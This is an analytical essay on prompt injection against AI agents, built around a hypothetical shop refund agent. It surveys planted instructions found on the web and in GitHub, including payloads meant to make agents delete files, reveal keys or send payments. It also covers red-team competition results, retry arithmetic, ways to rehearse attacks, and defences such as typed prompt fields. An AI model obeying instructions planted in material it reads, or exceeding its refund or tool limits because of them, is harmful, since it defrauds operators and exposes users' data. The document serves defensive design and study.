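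Even a long run of failed attacks is limited evidence that an agent is secure. Simon Willison (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026) discusses a public challenge to hack an AI assistant in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He thinks training against injection is working, but still wouldn't deploy a system where one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

### What people have planted so far

Contest participants attack agents because someone pays them to. In 2026, several groups looked for people attacking agents on their own initiative. They found plenty of planted text, most of it nothing like the driver's note.

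Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from the public archive Common Crawl, and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI, typically by making it output nonsense. Others were meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 were meant to steal data. The sites' own operators wrote nearly four-fifths of the instructions, which suggests many operators wanted to keep scrapers away from their content.

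The researchers also tested whether such text works, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to 0.2–1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Summarising is a fairly safe task, however. The search also relied on a list of 3,963 suspicious phrases, so it would probably have missed instructions that a careful attacker had worded like a shop's refund policy.

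Google searched the same archive and reached a similar conclusion. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and attempts to keep AI systems out, plus a few crude efforts at theft or destruction. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise may be from a small base. The archive leaves out most social media.

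Security companies have found more threatening examples. In April 2026 Forcepoint published ten payloads (planted instructions) from live web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one with instructions to delete files, one with instructions to reveal a secret key, and one with complete directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Forcepoint's researcher inferred from the exact amount and steps that the payment payload was meant for immediate use. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show that any agent paid.

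Forcepoint also thought that identical wording on several sites pointed to organised tooling, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Repeated wording is weak evidence of that. In the search by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the planted instructions, including the defensive ones, so people with different aims evidently copy from one another.

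In July, Zscaler reported two campaigns that do look like ordinary crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one that used a fake software documentation page. Hidden text directed coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key and sending payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker also used the page to try to cheat human programmers. Zscaler ran its own agent against the page with 26 models, and four of them paid. The other campaign imitated a cryptocurrency site called DeBank. Two models accepted the fake as genuine, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

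These payments took place in Zscaler's test environment. The magazine's reports on Forcepoint and Zscaler mention no actual victim.

The GitHub study comes closest to the driver's situation, because most of the attackers it found were strangers writing text that another organisation's agent would read. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for hidden text, and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. They found four more in READMEs. Hidden notes that projects left for their own agents were far more common than attacks. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attackers must have looked up. The most common aim was to steal passwords or access tokens.

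One attack needed almost no technical skill. A small game on Discord had a bot that passed players' feature requests to a coding agent. One player requested a new command that would also secretly award him a million points. The coding agent received its instructions through software, but those instructions included the player's request.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Some of the attackers were probably security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works.

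There is much more evidence of planted text than of harm from it. This may be partly because most planted text is crude and current models mostly ignore it. But searches for planted text cover public pages, not a supplier's invoice or a courier's notes. A victim whose agent reported nothing unusual also might not know there was anything to disclose.

At least one case suggests that agents in real use obey hidden text. A project called Fleet hid a request in its template for proposed code changes, asking any AI agent that filled it in to identify itself. Nakibly and Babo looked at one such change and found that the contributor's agent had complied.

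## What an attacker loses when direct access is closed

The driver with the coffee machine never needed a chat window, so a shop may wonder what it gains by closing one. The argument for closing it has four steps:

1. A chat window gives an attacker free choice of words, many tries, sight of each reply, the chance to build up to a request over several turns, and a place in the prompt that developers train the model to obey.
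2. Closing the chat removes these five advantages.
3. The channels that remain open don't give them back.
4. An outsider is therefore much less likely to get the agent to misuse its tools.

Closing the chat window stops attacks made through it. The open questions are how much each advantage of direct access helped the attacker, and whether a notes field or an email inbox restores it. An attacker who can write the courier's notes can again choose words freely, and only typed fields, such as dates or numbers, would prevent that. Whether the attacker regains the other four advantages depends more on the details.

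### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and no try affects another. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The best-defended model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had an attack success rate of p = 0.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1.5% in three tries, about 5% in ten, 39% in a hundred and 50% in 139. A script can send a hundred messages to an open chat in an evening, while the driver needs another expensive parcel and another accomplice for each try. If he manages three tries, his chance is 1.5% instead of 39% against the same model.

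For the shop, n is the total number of tries by everyone. If 200 drivers each plant one note, the chance that at least one gets paid is 63%. Closing the chat therefore also helps by reducing the number of people who can try, from anyone with a browser to those who handle the shop's parcels.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the formula assumes independent tries with a fixed chance of success. It also warns that mistakes by the judge, the program that scores each try, accumulate in the same way. If the judge wrongly reports success in 1% of tries, there is a 63% chance that it will report at least one success in a hundred tries, even if no attack works.

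Real attempts aren't independent, as the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol already suggested. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier on Security all give success rates for Claude models by number of attempts, so the rates are easy to compare with the formula.

| Model and test | One try | Several tries | Formula's prediction | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
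| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.9% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% | Schneier on Security |

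The formula's prediction is too high every time, and the gap widens with the number of tries, probably because some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose there are ten refund agents. Nine never fall for a note, and the tenth falls for one in twenty, so the average rate is 0.5%. An attacker who picks one agent at random and tries it a hundred times has about a 10% chance of success, because he has probably picked one that never fails. If he picks an agent at random for each try instead, the formula is accurate and his chance is 39%.

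*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction for harmful requests. It models how the chance of success varies between requests with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Under this model, the chance that an attacker's n tries at one request all fail shrinks roughly like n^−α, far more slowly than the formula's (1 − p)^n. When α is small, many requests hardly ever succeed, so repeating them is mostly wasted effort.

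Repeating the same prompt may gain an attacker almost nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test meant to measure a hundred tries per request. The attack template produced the same prompt every time, and the target model ran with the randomness in its answers switched off, so the hundred tries were nearly equivalent to one. The paper recommends counting the model's distinct responses.

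VentureBeat also reports a test in which all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without added safeguards. Limiting the number of attempts helps an operator most when each attempt has a small but real chance of success. It helps little when that chance is close to zero or already as high as one in six.

### What an attacker learns from replies

An attacker in a chat can learn from each refusal, but the driver sees only whether his friend gets paid. If no money comes, he can't tell whether the agent skipped his note, recognised the trick, or tried to pay and was blocked by a limit.

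Tests of PIPETTE, a system that retrains agents against varied injections, show some of the value of feedback to an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), off-the-shelf attacks succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts against agents trained this way, while attackers who rewrote their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of a set of 40 tasks. The difference can't be credited to feedback alone, because the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against an unprotected model, and 250 tries would have helped even an attacker who learned nothing from them.

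Other evidence suggests that many jailbreaks succeed with little help from the model's replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP, an automated method that revises a jailbreak after each failure. Of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, before there was much to learn from. Against Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 did. The most effective method against Fable 5.1 was PAP, which rewrites a request as a persuasive appeal and makes no revisions after a failure.

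These jailbreaks were sent directly to a model, so the results may not apply to planted notes. If they do, an attacker with a good set of prepared wordings loses little by not seeing the replies.

### Building up over several turns

Cisco tested attacks on 15 models, using both single messages and conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives success rates of 2.2–64.9% for single messages and 7.9–88.3% for conversations. The rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but three Amazon models had lower rates in conversations.

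Part of this increase probably comes from retries. Cisco's conversations contained nearly five attacking prompts on average. If the company counted each broken conversation once, five independent tries at the single-message rates would produce about 13% for GPT-5.4 and 17% for Opus 4.6. By this rough estimate, building up the attack over several messages added a lot against GPT-5.4 and nothing against Opus 4.6. The tests also covered topics such as hate speech and specialised advice, where a model only has to produce text. *AJAR* tested three methods of gradual persuasion, and two worked less well once the model had tools.

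An attack in a delivery note has to succeed in one message, so the driver loses the advantage of building it up over several. An operator can easily restore this advantage. If the refund agent answers customers' emails, an attacker can use an email thread as a slow chat and read the agent's replies. If the agent keeps a memory between runs, one note can make the next more likely to work.

### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

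The last advantage an attacker loses is rank, meaning the priority a chat message has over material the agent reads, such as a delivery note. In the largest test that covered both routes, attackers did better per try through the material the agent reads, even though its lower rank should have made them do worse.

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran this competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes how almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent had a job, simulated tools and rules, and the participant tried to make it break a specified rule. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients. It was allowed to open only the current user's record, and the participant had to obtain someone else's. Software judged most attempts, and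 human experts heard appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. Every model broke every kind of rule at some point. The organisers also calculated success rates by session, which come out higher, presumably because one session could contain many attempts:

| Kind of violation | Direct attacks, % of sessions | Indirect attacks, % of sessions |
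|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0 | No indirect attacks |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often at causing prohibited actions, the category closest to a wrongful refund. The gap appears in every category that had both kinds, so it isn't due only to a different mix of goals. If a shop closes the refund agent's chat but keeps pasting the courier's notes into the context, it has probably left the more vulnerable route open.

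One plausible explanation is that developers have spent years training models to distrust users who ask for something forbidden, but a planted instruction may look like part of an honest user's task.

The direct and indirect attacks in the table came from different scenarios, some of which may have been easier. The indirect attackers also had nearly everything that a closed chat is supposed to remove, since they watched the agent respond in real time and could revise and retry. The table therefore doesn't show that a note from a driver would succeed 27% of the time, or that the same attack works better when it moves from the chat to a file.

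An attacker with an open chat can also make up for a lower success rate per session by trying more often, and can hold six sessions in a morning. If sessions were independent, six chat sessions at 5.7% each would give the attacker a 30% chance of at least one success, slightly more than the 27.1% chance from one indirect session.

After the competition, the organisers built a benchmark. They took 4,700 attacks that had already worked, filtered them for quality, and replayed them against 19 models. Most agents broke their rules in 20–60% of the tested behaviours after a single query and in nearly all of them after 10–100 queries. These figures, which people often quote as competition results, show what an attacker can do with a collection of proven attacks, and they overstate what a stranger could do with his first message. The attacks also worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which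 hadn't been in the competition.

All these models are now out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios when Anthropic's product safeguards were in place.

The difference between the two routes, however, seems to persist in newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attack attempts and 3.77% of indirect ones. Here too the two figures come from different tests. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, produced the direct attacks, and the low rate may partly reflect training against it. But the indirect rate is about 75 times the direct one, so these problems would have to distort the comparison a great deal for the chat to be the weaker route.

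### Attackers who can only send email

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge comes closer to the driver's position. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people attacked an email assistant (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025). A simulated user asked the assistant for a summary or asked it a question, and the assistant then read several emails, including one the participant had written. The participant won if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, that message had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email.

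The participants had no chat window and never saw the assistant's replies. They also didn't know its system prompt or the exact name of its email tool. But after each submission, the organisers told them whether the assistant had received the email, whether a detector had caught it, whether the assistant had called the tool, and whether the address and content were right. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the participants knew which defences they faced. A real attacker would learn only whether the email they wanted the assistant to send had arrived.

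In the first round, about 3,000 of 370,724 submissions (0.8%) passed every stage. This low rate was mostly due to the detectors rather than the lack of a chat window. The detectors flagged about 21,400 other submissions that had got the assistant to send exactly the right message. Without the detectors, the success rate would have been closer to 6.6%.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many of the teams that took on each defence eventually beat it. At the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model that judged each email, and 17% beat all the defences together. In the second round, which had stronger defences, no team beat the full set protecting GPT-4o-mini.

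One drawback was that the first-round settings falsely flagged 10% of 1,000 ordinary business emails from the archive of the energy company Enron. That rate might be tolerable for a refund agent if a person reads the flagged messages, though reading them would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

After the challenge, the researchers replayed the attacks on models they hadn't been aimed at. The attacks triggered the forbidden tool call 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 22.8% of the time on GPT-5 with extended reasoning. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of techniques that had worked, with no chance to revise any of them. Ten of these (2%) worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 (18%) on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

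That last test comes closest to the position of an attacker who writes without seeing the results. A success rate of one in fifty is poor for a driver, who risks his job with each try, but good for somebody sending thousands of emails. The smaller model's result also matters to operators, who often choose small models for routine work because they are cheap.

LLMail-Inject gave no participants a chat window, so it can't measure how much attackers lose without one. The 2025 competition included attacks with and without a chat window but gave live feedback on both. A direct measurement would need to give all attackers the same agent and goal, with some using a chat and others limited to leaving a note whose effect they couldn't watch.

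### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which more than 15 AI agents, each with a computer, an email account and web access, work on shared goals such as organising an event. From April to August 2025, anyone watching could write in the agents' group chat. Viewers helped the agents when they got stuck, sent them on random errands and sometimes trolled them. The project then switched off the open chat and kept the agents running.

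Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers closed the chat to see what the agents would do by themselves, and to be confident that the agents' strategies were their own. Security was not the reason. The early agents had been so bad at using computers that they needed viewers' help, but by then more capable models could manage alone.

Binksmith qualifies this with "probably" because the agents still browse the web and receive email. People and other AI agents do write to them with suggestions and distractions, but he says this is infrequent and the agents often don't read the messages or act on them.

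Closing the chat seems to have greatly reduced outside influence without ending it. That fits the argument about numbers, since typing into a chat on the page is much easier than finding an agent's address and writing an email. But this is weak evidence about attacks, because Binksmith gives no counts, the models improved over the same period, and few of the people writing in were trying to steal anything.

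The Village also has a gap that a shop might easily copy. Its agents need the organisers' approval to contact a stranger, but not to reply to someone who wrote first, so an outsider can start a conversation with an agent by sending an email that it answers.

### Grades of access

An operator can also choose something between an open chat and none.

| Who can message the agent | What an attacker needs first | What limits the number of tries |
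|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Nothing | Very little, since he can start new sessions |
| Logged-in customers | An account, his own or a stolen one | Limits on each account, which the shop can also close |
| Vetted users, such as approved trade buyers | To pass the check, or the login of someone who has | The same limits, with far fewer accounts to watch |
| Staff only | A job at the shop, or a staff login | Logs with a name on every message |
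| Nobody | A way to write into something the agent reads | Whatever that source allows |

Requiring a login for an open chat limits how many attempts an attacker can make and ties them to an account. It also lets ordinary software identify the user, so the refund tool can reject any order that doesn't belong to that user's account. The model is no better at resisting a given message, but this check limits a successful jailbreak to the attacker's own orders.

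Vetting mostly reduces the number of people who can message the agent. The Wall Street Journal's shop agent kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it, but gave its stock away after nearly 70 could. Most of those 70 were no more hostile than the first few, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who is good at arguing and has time to keep trying.

Limiting an agent to staff stops outside users from prompting it directly, but third parties can still plant instructions in the material it reads. The accounts agent that opened the supplier's invoice, for example, worked only for employees. Staff-only agents also tend to have more powerful tools, since a shop will give its accountants' agent access to data that it would never show to a customer's agent. A planted instruction that gets through may therefore do more harm than it would in a public chatbot.

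If the agent has no users, software starts every run. This makes the shop's service worse. A customer whose lamp arrived intact but in the wrong colour, for example, may find no suitable option on the web form and have to wait for a person. That may be worth it for an agent that pays out money. An agent that only looks up delivery dates has little to protect, so closing its chat would annoy customers for almost no gain.

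### Ways around a closed chat

An attacker can rehearse on his own imitation of the shop's agent. He rents the same model, guesses at the system prompt and tools, and tries out notes until one works reliably. He has unlimited tries, sees every reply and can take as long as he likes. He then needs to use the real agent only once. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because rehearsing gives him back most of what he lost when the chat was closed, and the shop can't see him doing it.

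Rehearsal works better the more closely the copy resembles the original. When Abdelnabi and colleagues moved their collected attacks from the email assistant to a coding agent with a different system prompt and task, without adjusting them, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 58% to 37%. This suggests that a rough guess at the shop's setup may be good enough. The 2025 competition found that models from the same developer share weaknesses, so the attacker may not need to know exactly which model the shop runs.

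The shop can make rehearsal harder by keeping its prompt and tool names private. Closing the chat helps, since an outsider can no longer ask the agent to reveal them. But the driver can still learn a lot about the refund procedure by returning a lamp.

An attacker can still retry by email, even without rehearsing the attack first. In the first round of LLMail-Inject, teams that eventually succeeded had made an average of 89 failed submissions against the text classifier, 159 against a detector that watched the model's internal activity, and 506 against the judging model. These numbers varied enormously between teams, and some succeeded far sooner. An attacker can send 500 emails from different addresses for next to nothing. A shop that notices the first 50 can stop reading the rest, but only if something counts suspicious messages across all senders. If the agent reads each email in a separate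 run and nobody keeps a tally, the attacker can keep retrying as he could in a chat window, though without seeing the replies.

Stolen accounts weaken the middle grades of access. If the shop allows each customer 20 messages a day, an attacker with 50 stolen logins can send 1,000. He can also claim refunds on the victims' orders, because a tool that checks whether an order belongs to the account will accept the claim. The shop needs a check on where the money goes, such as a rule in the payment software that refunds return only to the card that paid, so that he can't collect the money even if he can still annoy the victims.

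The shop knows who its few insiders are, but some of them have more influence over the agent than any outsider could get. An employee who can edit the system prompt or the template doesn't need to attack the agent, because it already gives his instructions the highest priority. The shop can require a second person to approve each change, and can keep the refund limit in software that the employee can't alter.

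The driver is somewhere between an insider and a stranger. He has no login at the shop, but he has an employer and a route, and there is a record of every note he wrote. The shop could trace the coffee machine to him by comparing the refunds with the notes.

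## Why a prompt built from structured data is harder to attack

The shop could also replace the courier's free-text notes with a list of delivery outcomes, such as "handed over" or "left with a neighbour". The driver then couldn't write any text of their own, including a forged refund procedure.

Developers who say they control an agent's prompt often mean something weaker than this.

### Three meanings of a controlled prompt

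| Kind of prompt | In the refund agent | What an outsider can add |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the operator | The shop writes the system prompt, and the customer's message follows it | Any wording |
| Assembled by software | A template takes in the order record and the courier's notes | Any wording that fits in the notes |
| Typed throughout | The same template, but every slot accepts only a number, a date or an item from a list | A choice among values the shop already allows |

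A prompt template restricts what an attacker can write only if every slot is limited to a specific type of data, such as a number or a date. Wording the template carefully doesn't limit the text inserted later, and the software that fills the template copies in a hostile note the same way it copies a harmless one.

A carelessly assembled prompt can even help an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, warns against placing untrusted values in developer messages, OpenAI's term for messages that carry the operator's instructions. Text pasted there gives an attacker the most control. For example, if a shop pastes a courier's notes into its system prompt, the courier has more control over the model than a customer writing in the chat.

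Data can also be neatly formatted without being typed. JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, gives each item a named field, but a field called "summary" can hold a whole paragraph. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) had one agent turn emails into JSON summaries for another agent to act on, and found injected content in 63.7% of the summaries. None of those attacks succeeded, which Cheng and Tsao credit mostly to the separation between the two agents. When a single agent did both jobs and had to write JSON, 92 of 649 attacks succeeded.

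### Counting the prompts

Suppose the refund agent's template has four slots, all typed:

- the reason for the refund, which the customer picks from six codes on the web form
- the state of the order, one of five
- the number of days since delivery, from 0 to 90
- the customer's tier in the loyalty scheme, one of three

The template can produce 6 × 5 × 91 × 3 = 8,190 different prompts, and the shop wrote every word of them.

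Measuring this in bits makes it easier to compare with free text. A slot with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, because each bit doubles the number of possibilities. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same measure to agents. The capacity of a noiseless channel depends only on how many different outputs it can produce, so a developer can find the capacity by counting those outputs.

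| Input | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The whole template | 8,190 | 13.0 |
| The customer's reason code | 6 | 2.6 |
| A free-text note of 200 characters | 95^200, using the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard | About 1,300 |

The figure for free text is a maximum, since most strings of 200 characters are gibberish. But even at one bit of information per character, a common rough estimate for English, the driver could choose among 2^200 possible notes, which is a 61-digit number.

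The customer has more influence over the prompt than 2.6 bits. He can choose the number of days by waiting to claim, which adds at most 6.5 bits, and he can reach a higher tier by spending more. But he can still only choose among prompts that the shop wrote.

The number of possible prompts is small because the shop leaves some data out of the template. If the template also included the refund amount, to the cent and up to $1,000, the number would rise to about 819 million. The payment software can look up the amount and the order number, so the model doesn't need either to decide whether a refund is due.

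Bits measure how much an outsider can choose, but even a single bit can cause a large loss. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks data types by how much information they can carry, with a true-or-false value below a list and a list below free text. Its policies can let an agent take a consequential action based on a true-or-false value drawn from untrusted text, on the grounds that the text then has only one bit of influence. That seems reasonable if the bit determines whether the agent sends a reminder, but much less so if it determines whether the agent refunds a $900 coffee machine.

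### Testing every prompt in advance

The shop can run all 8,190 prompts and correct any mistakes before customers use the agent. For each prompt, software records whether the agent pays, refuses or passes the case to a person, and compares that with the refund rules. The shop can't do this for a notes field, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible notes and an attacker needs just one that they missed.

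But if the shop knows the right answer to all 8,190 prompts, it could store the answers in a table instead of using a model. For a decision this simple, it probably should. A model is more useful when the facts don't fit into four slots, such as when someone has to work out from a courier's account what happened to a parcel. Those jobs require the model to read text, though, so the shop usually can't test every possible prompt.

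Random sampling weakens the test even when there are few prompts. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a prompt that gives the right answer on one run may give a wrong one on the next. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a bug-fixing agent that saw only short hints another model drew from the bug reports, not the reports themselves. Attackers who controlled the hints got the agent to do something harmful in 11 of 232 runs. When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, the agent did nothing harmful in any of the 55 reruns, so a test that ran each case once could easily have passed them all.

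A prompt that goes wrong 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing five test runs. To have a 95% chance of catching the mistake, the shop would need to run that prompt 299 times, which comes to about 2.4 million runs for the full set of prompts. Turning off the model's randomness removes most of this problem, but the shop would still have to repeat the tests whenever the provider changed the model.

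The count also covers only the text at the start of a run. If the agent then looks up the courier's notes, the driver's wording enters the context and the shop is back to 1,300 bits. To keep the count low, the shop also has to restrict lookup results to predefined values. A lookup that returned one of four delivery outcomes would raise the total to 32,760, which the shop could still test.

Some fields that look typed aren't strict enough. A whole number with no upper limit can run to 400 digits, which carry as many bits as the 200-character note. A model may never decode such a number into words, but the shop has no reason to accept one as the number of days since delivery. Checking only the format of a field can also be too weak. An email address must contain an @ sign, but the part before it can spell out a short phrase. Names, street addresses and product titles are free text, even if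 the database labels them as something else.

Keeping a text field short makes it safer. When Hu and colleagues raised the limit on hints from 50 to 200 characters, the agent fixed more bugs, but an automated attacker also succeeded more often. Their defence relies on the observation that recent models fall only for fairly long injections, and they acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee. The shop can't test everything that might appear in even a 50-character field.

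### Where the comparison with databases fails

A typed template protects the agent only by limiting what can enter the prompt. A parameterised database query also has fixed wording with slots for values, but it is safe whatever the slots hold. If a programmer later adds a slot for comments to both, only the prompt becomes unsafe.

An allow-list is a closer match for a typed field. Query parameters can hold values but not column names, so a programmer who lets customers choose how to sort a list checks each choice against an allow-list of permitted columns.

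David C of the National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix. He prefers to think of a model as a confused deputy that is "inherently confusable", and he tells operators to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model. He adds that attacks on databases peaked around 2010, when many websites already used SQL but few had dealt with the risk. He fears a similar wave of attacks on systems that use language models.

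Typed fields follow some of his advice. He is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since attackers can reword a phrase endlessly. A typed field instead lists what it accepts, and ordinary code does the checking, so rewording a malicious phrase won't get it accepted. But he also wants designers to focus on safeguards that constrain what the system can do, rather than just on keeping malicious content away from the model. Typed fields don't limit what the refund tool can do, so the shop still needs a limit in the payment software.

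### Restricting untrusted text to a few types

Much of what agents need to know arrives as free text, and not everyone who writes it can be made to fill in a web form. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model to convert the text into structured data. This model reads the untrusted text but cannot act on the user's behalf. It passes a set of typed values to a second model, which chooses the actions and never reads the text.

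The values can be whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false answers or items from a list that the developer has vetted. The reading model can pass on several values at once, but the researchers cap the length of any list because an attacker might otherwise encode a message in a long series of harmless values. The model provider's software enforces the types, so even an injection that takes over the reading model completely can only make it return wrong values of the allowed types.

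Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way and compared each with an ordinary version:

| Agent | What crosses as typed values | Tasks completed: ordinary, typed | Attack success: ordinary, typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | The time slots the other person suggests | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
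| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | The kind of bug, the likely scale of the fix, and file and line numbers | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The attack rate measures something different for each agent. For the shopping agent, it is the share of normally found products that the agent passed over in at least three of five trials because of a planted review. For the calendar agent, it is the share of 100 email conversations in which the agent gave away private details of the user's events. For the bug fixer, it is the share of 180 bug reports after which the agent created a file the attacker had asked for.

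The researchers used only one fixed injection for each agent, so the zeros would mean little as test results. They are more useful as a check on the design, in which no permitted value can hold an instruction. That restriction also applies to attacks nobody has tried, but only if all untrusted text has to pass through the form.

In the shopping agent, the acting model receives scores for the reviews but still reads the rest of the product page as text. Jacob and colleagues treat only the reviews as hostile, but on a marketplace where sellers write their own product descriptions, a dishonest seller could put an instruction in one.

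The calendar agent has a subtler gap because it copies the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar. This is safe at the time, since the acting model doesn't read the description. But the model can read the calendar when it arranges the next meeting, so an attacker could plant instructions in the description for it to read then. The tests simulated only one conversation per pair of people, so they wouldn't have revealed this. The designers could close the gap by treating stored descriptions as untrusted too.

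The bug fixer lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of ordinary language, which matters in bug reports because a user may explain what the program should have done. File and line numbers can't show that. The form also took considerable trial and error to design, and running at least two models makes the system more expensive. A refund agent would probably lose fewer successes, because most of the facts in a refund case are already in typed fields. It would lose the most in unusual cases, such as a parcel that the courier delivered twice.

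Several of the same researchers later worked on Twin Agent, partly because they considered typed interfaces too rigid. Twin Agent allowed hints of up to 100 characters, and its bug fixer solved 62.5% of its tasks, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary agent on the same set. But allowing hints gave up the guarantee, and the 11 harmful runs described above came from this agent. The two projects used different selections of bugs, so their completion rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that a sentence or two of free text recovers most of the lost usefulness but also allows some attacks to succeed again.

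### Letting the model choose the fields

Designing a form for every task is a lot of work, so *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) has the model do it. Before the agent calls a tool, the model specifies what data it expects, its format and any logical limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the call, the model extracts only those items from the result and discards the rest. A refund agent that needed a delivery date would receive the date from the driver's note without any suggestions the driver had written there.

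Some tasks need the full text of a long passage, such as an email that the user wants summarised. For these, Yu and colleagues add a second step, in which they show the passage to the model and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that prompted the call.

They tested both steps on AgentDojo with three standard attacks. Against gpt-oss-120b, the strongest attack succeeded in 26.5% of cases without a defence, 4.5% with parsing alone and 0.5% with both steps. Without an attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 61.9% to 54.6% with parsing and 48.5% with both steps. Qwen3-32b's completion rate fell further, from 83.5% to 45.4% with both steps, partly because the model tended to misclassify harmless data as an attack and delete it.

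This protects less well than the form used by Jacob and colleagues, even though both reduce text to a few expected items. Here a model applies the format while reading the attacker's text, so an attacker who fooled the model could get a whole sentence passed off as a delivery status. None of the three stock attacks targeted the parser, so their low success rates tell us little about how it would fare against an attacker who knows it is there. Having the model state the format before it receives the tool's result is worth keeping, because the result then can't influence the choice of format. Ordinary code could then enforce the format, at least for numbers, dates and short lists.

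OpenAI similarly advises developers to use fixed schemas between the steps of a workflow, so that only specific fields pass from one step to the next. It says this eliminates the free-form channels attackers use. Later on the same page, it says more cautiously that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but "don't fully remove" it. The more cautious claim is right, partly because OpenAI's examples of structure include not only fixed lists of values, which restrict what an attacker can put in a field, but also required field names, which only ensure that the field is there.

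### False values that pass every check

The customer who lies about a broken lamp can also lie on the web form, by picking "arrived damaged". This is fraud, and a type check can't detect it because "arrived damaged" is an allowed value.

A better model wouldn't detect a customer who falsely reports a broken lamp, because an honest customer with a broken lamp produces exactly the same prompt. Typed fields may even make this fraud harder to spot, since a written complaint sometimes contains a detail that doesn't fit. Long before they had agents, shops dealt with such customers by asking for photographs, requiring the item back or counting how often someone claims. These checks work just as well when an agent makes the decision.

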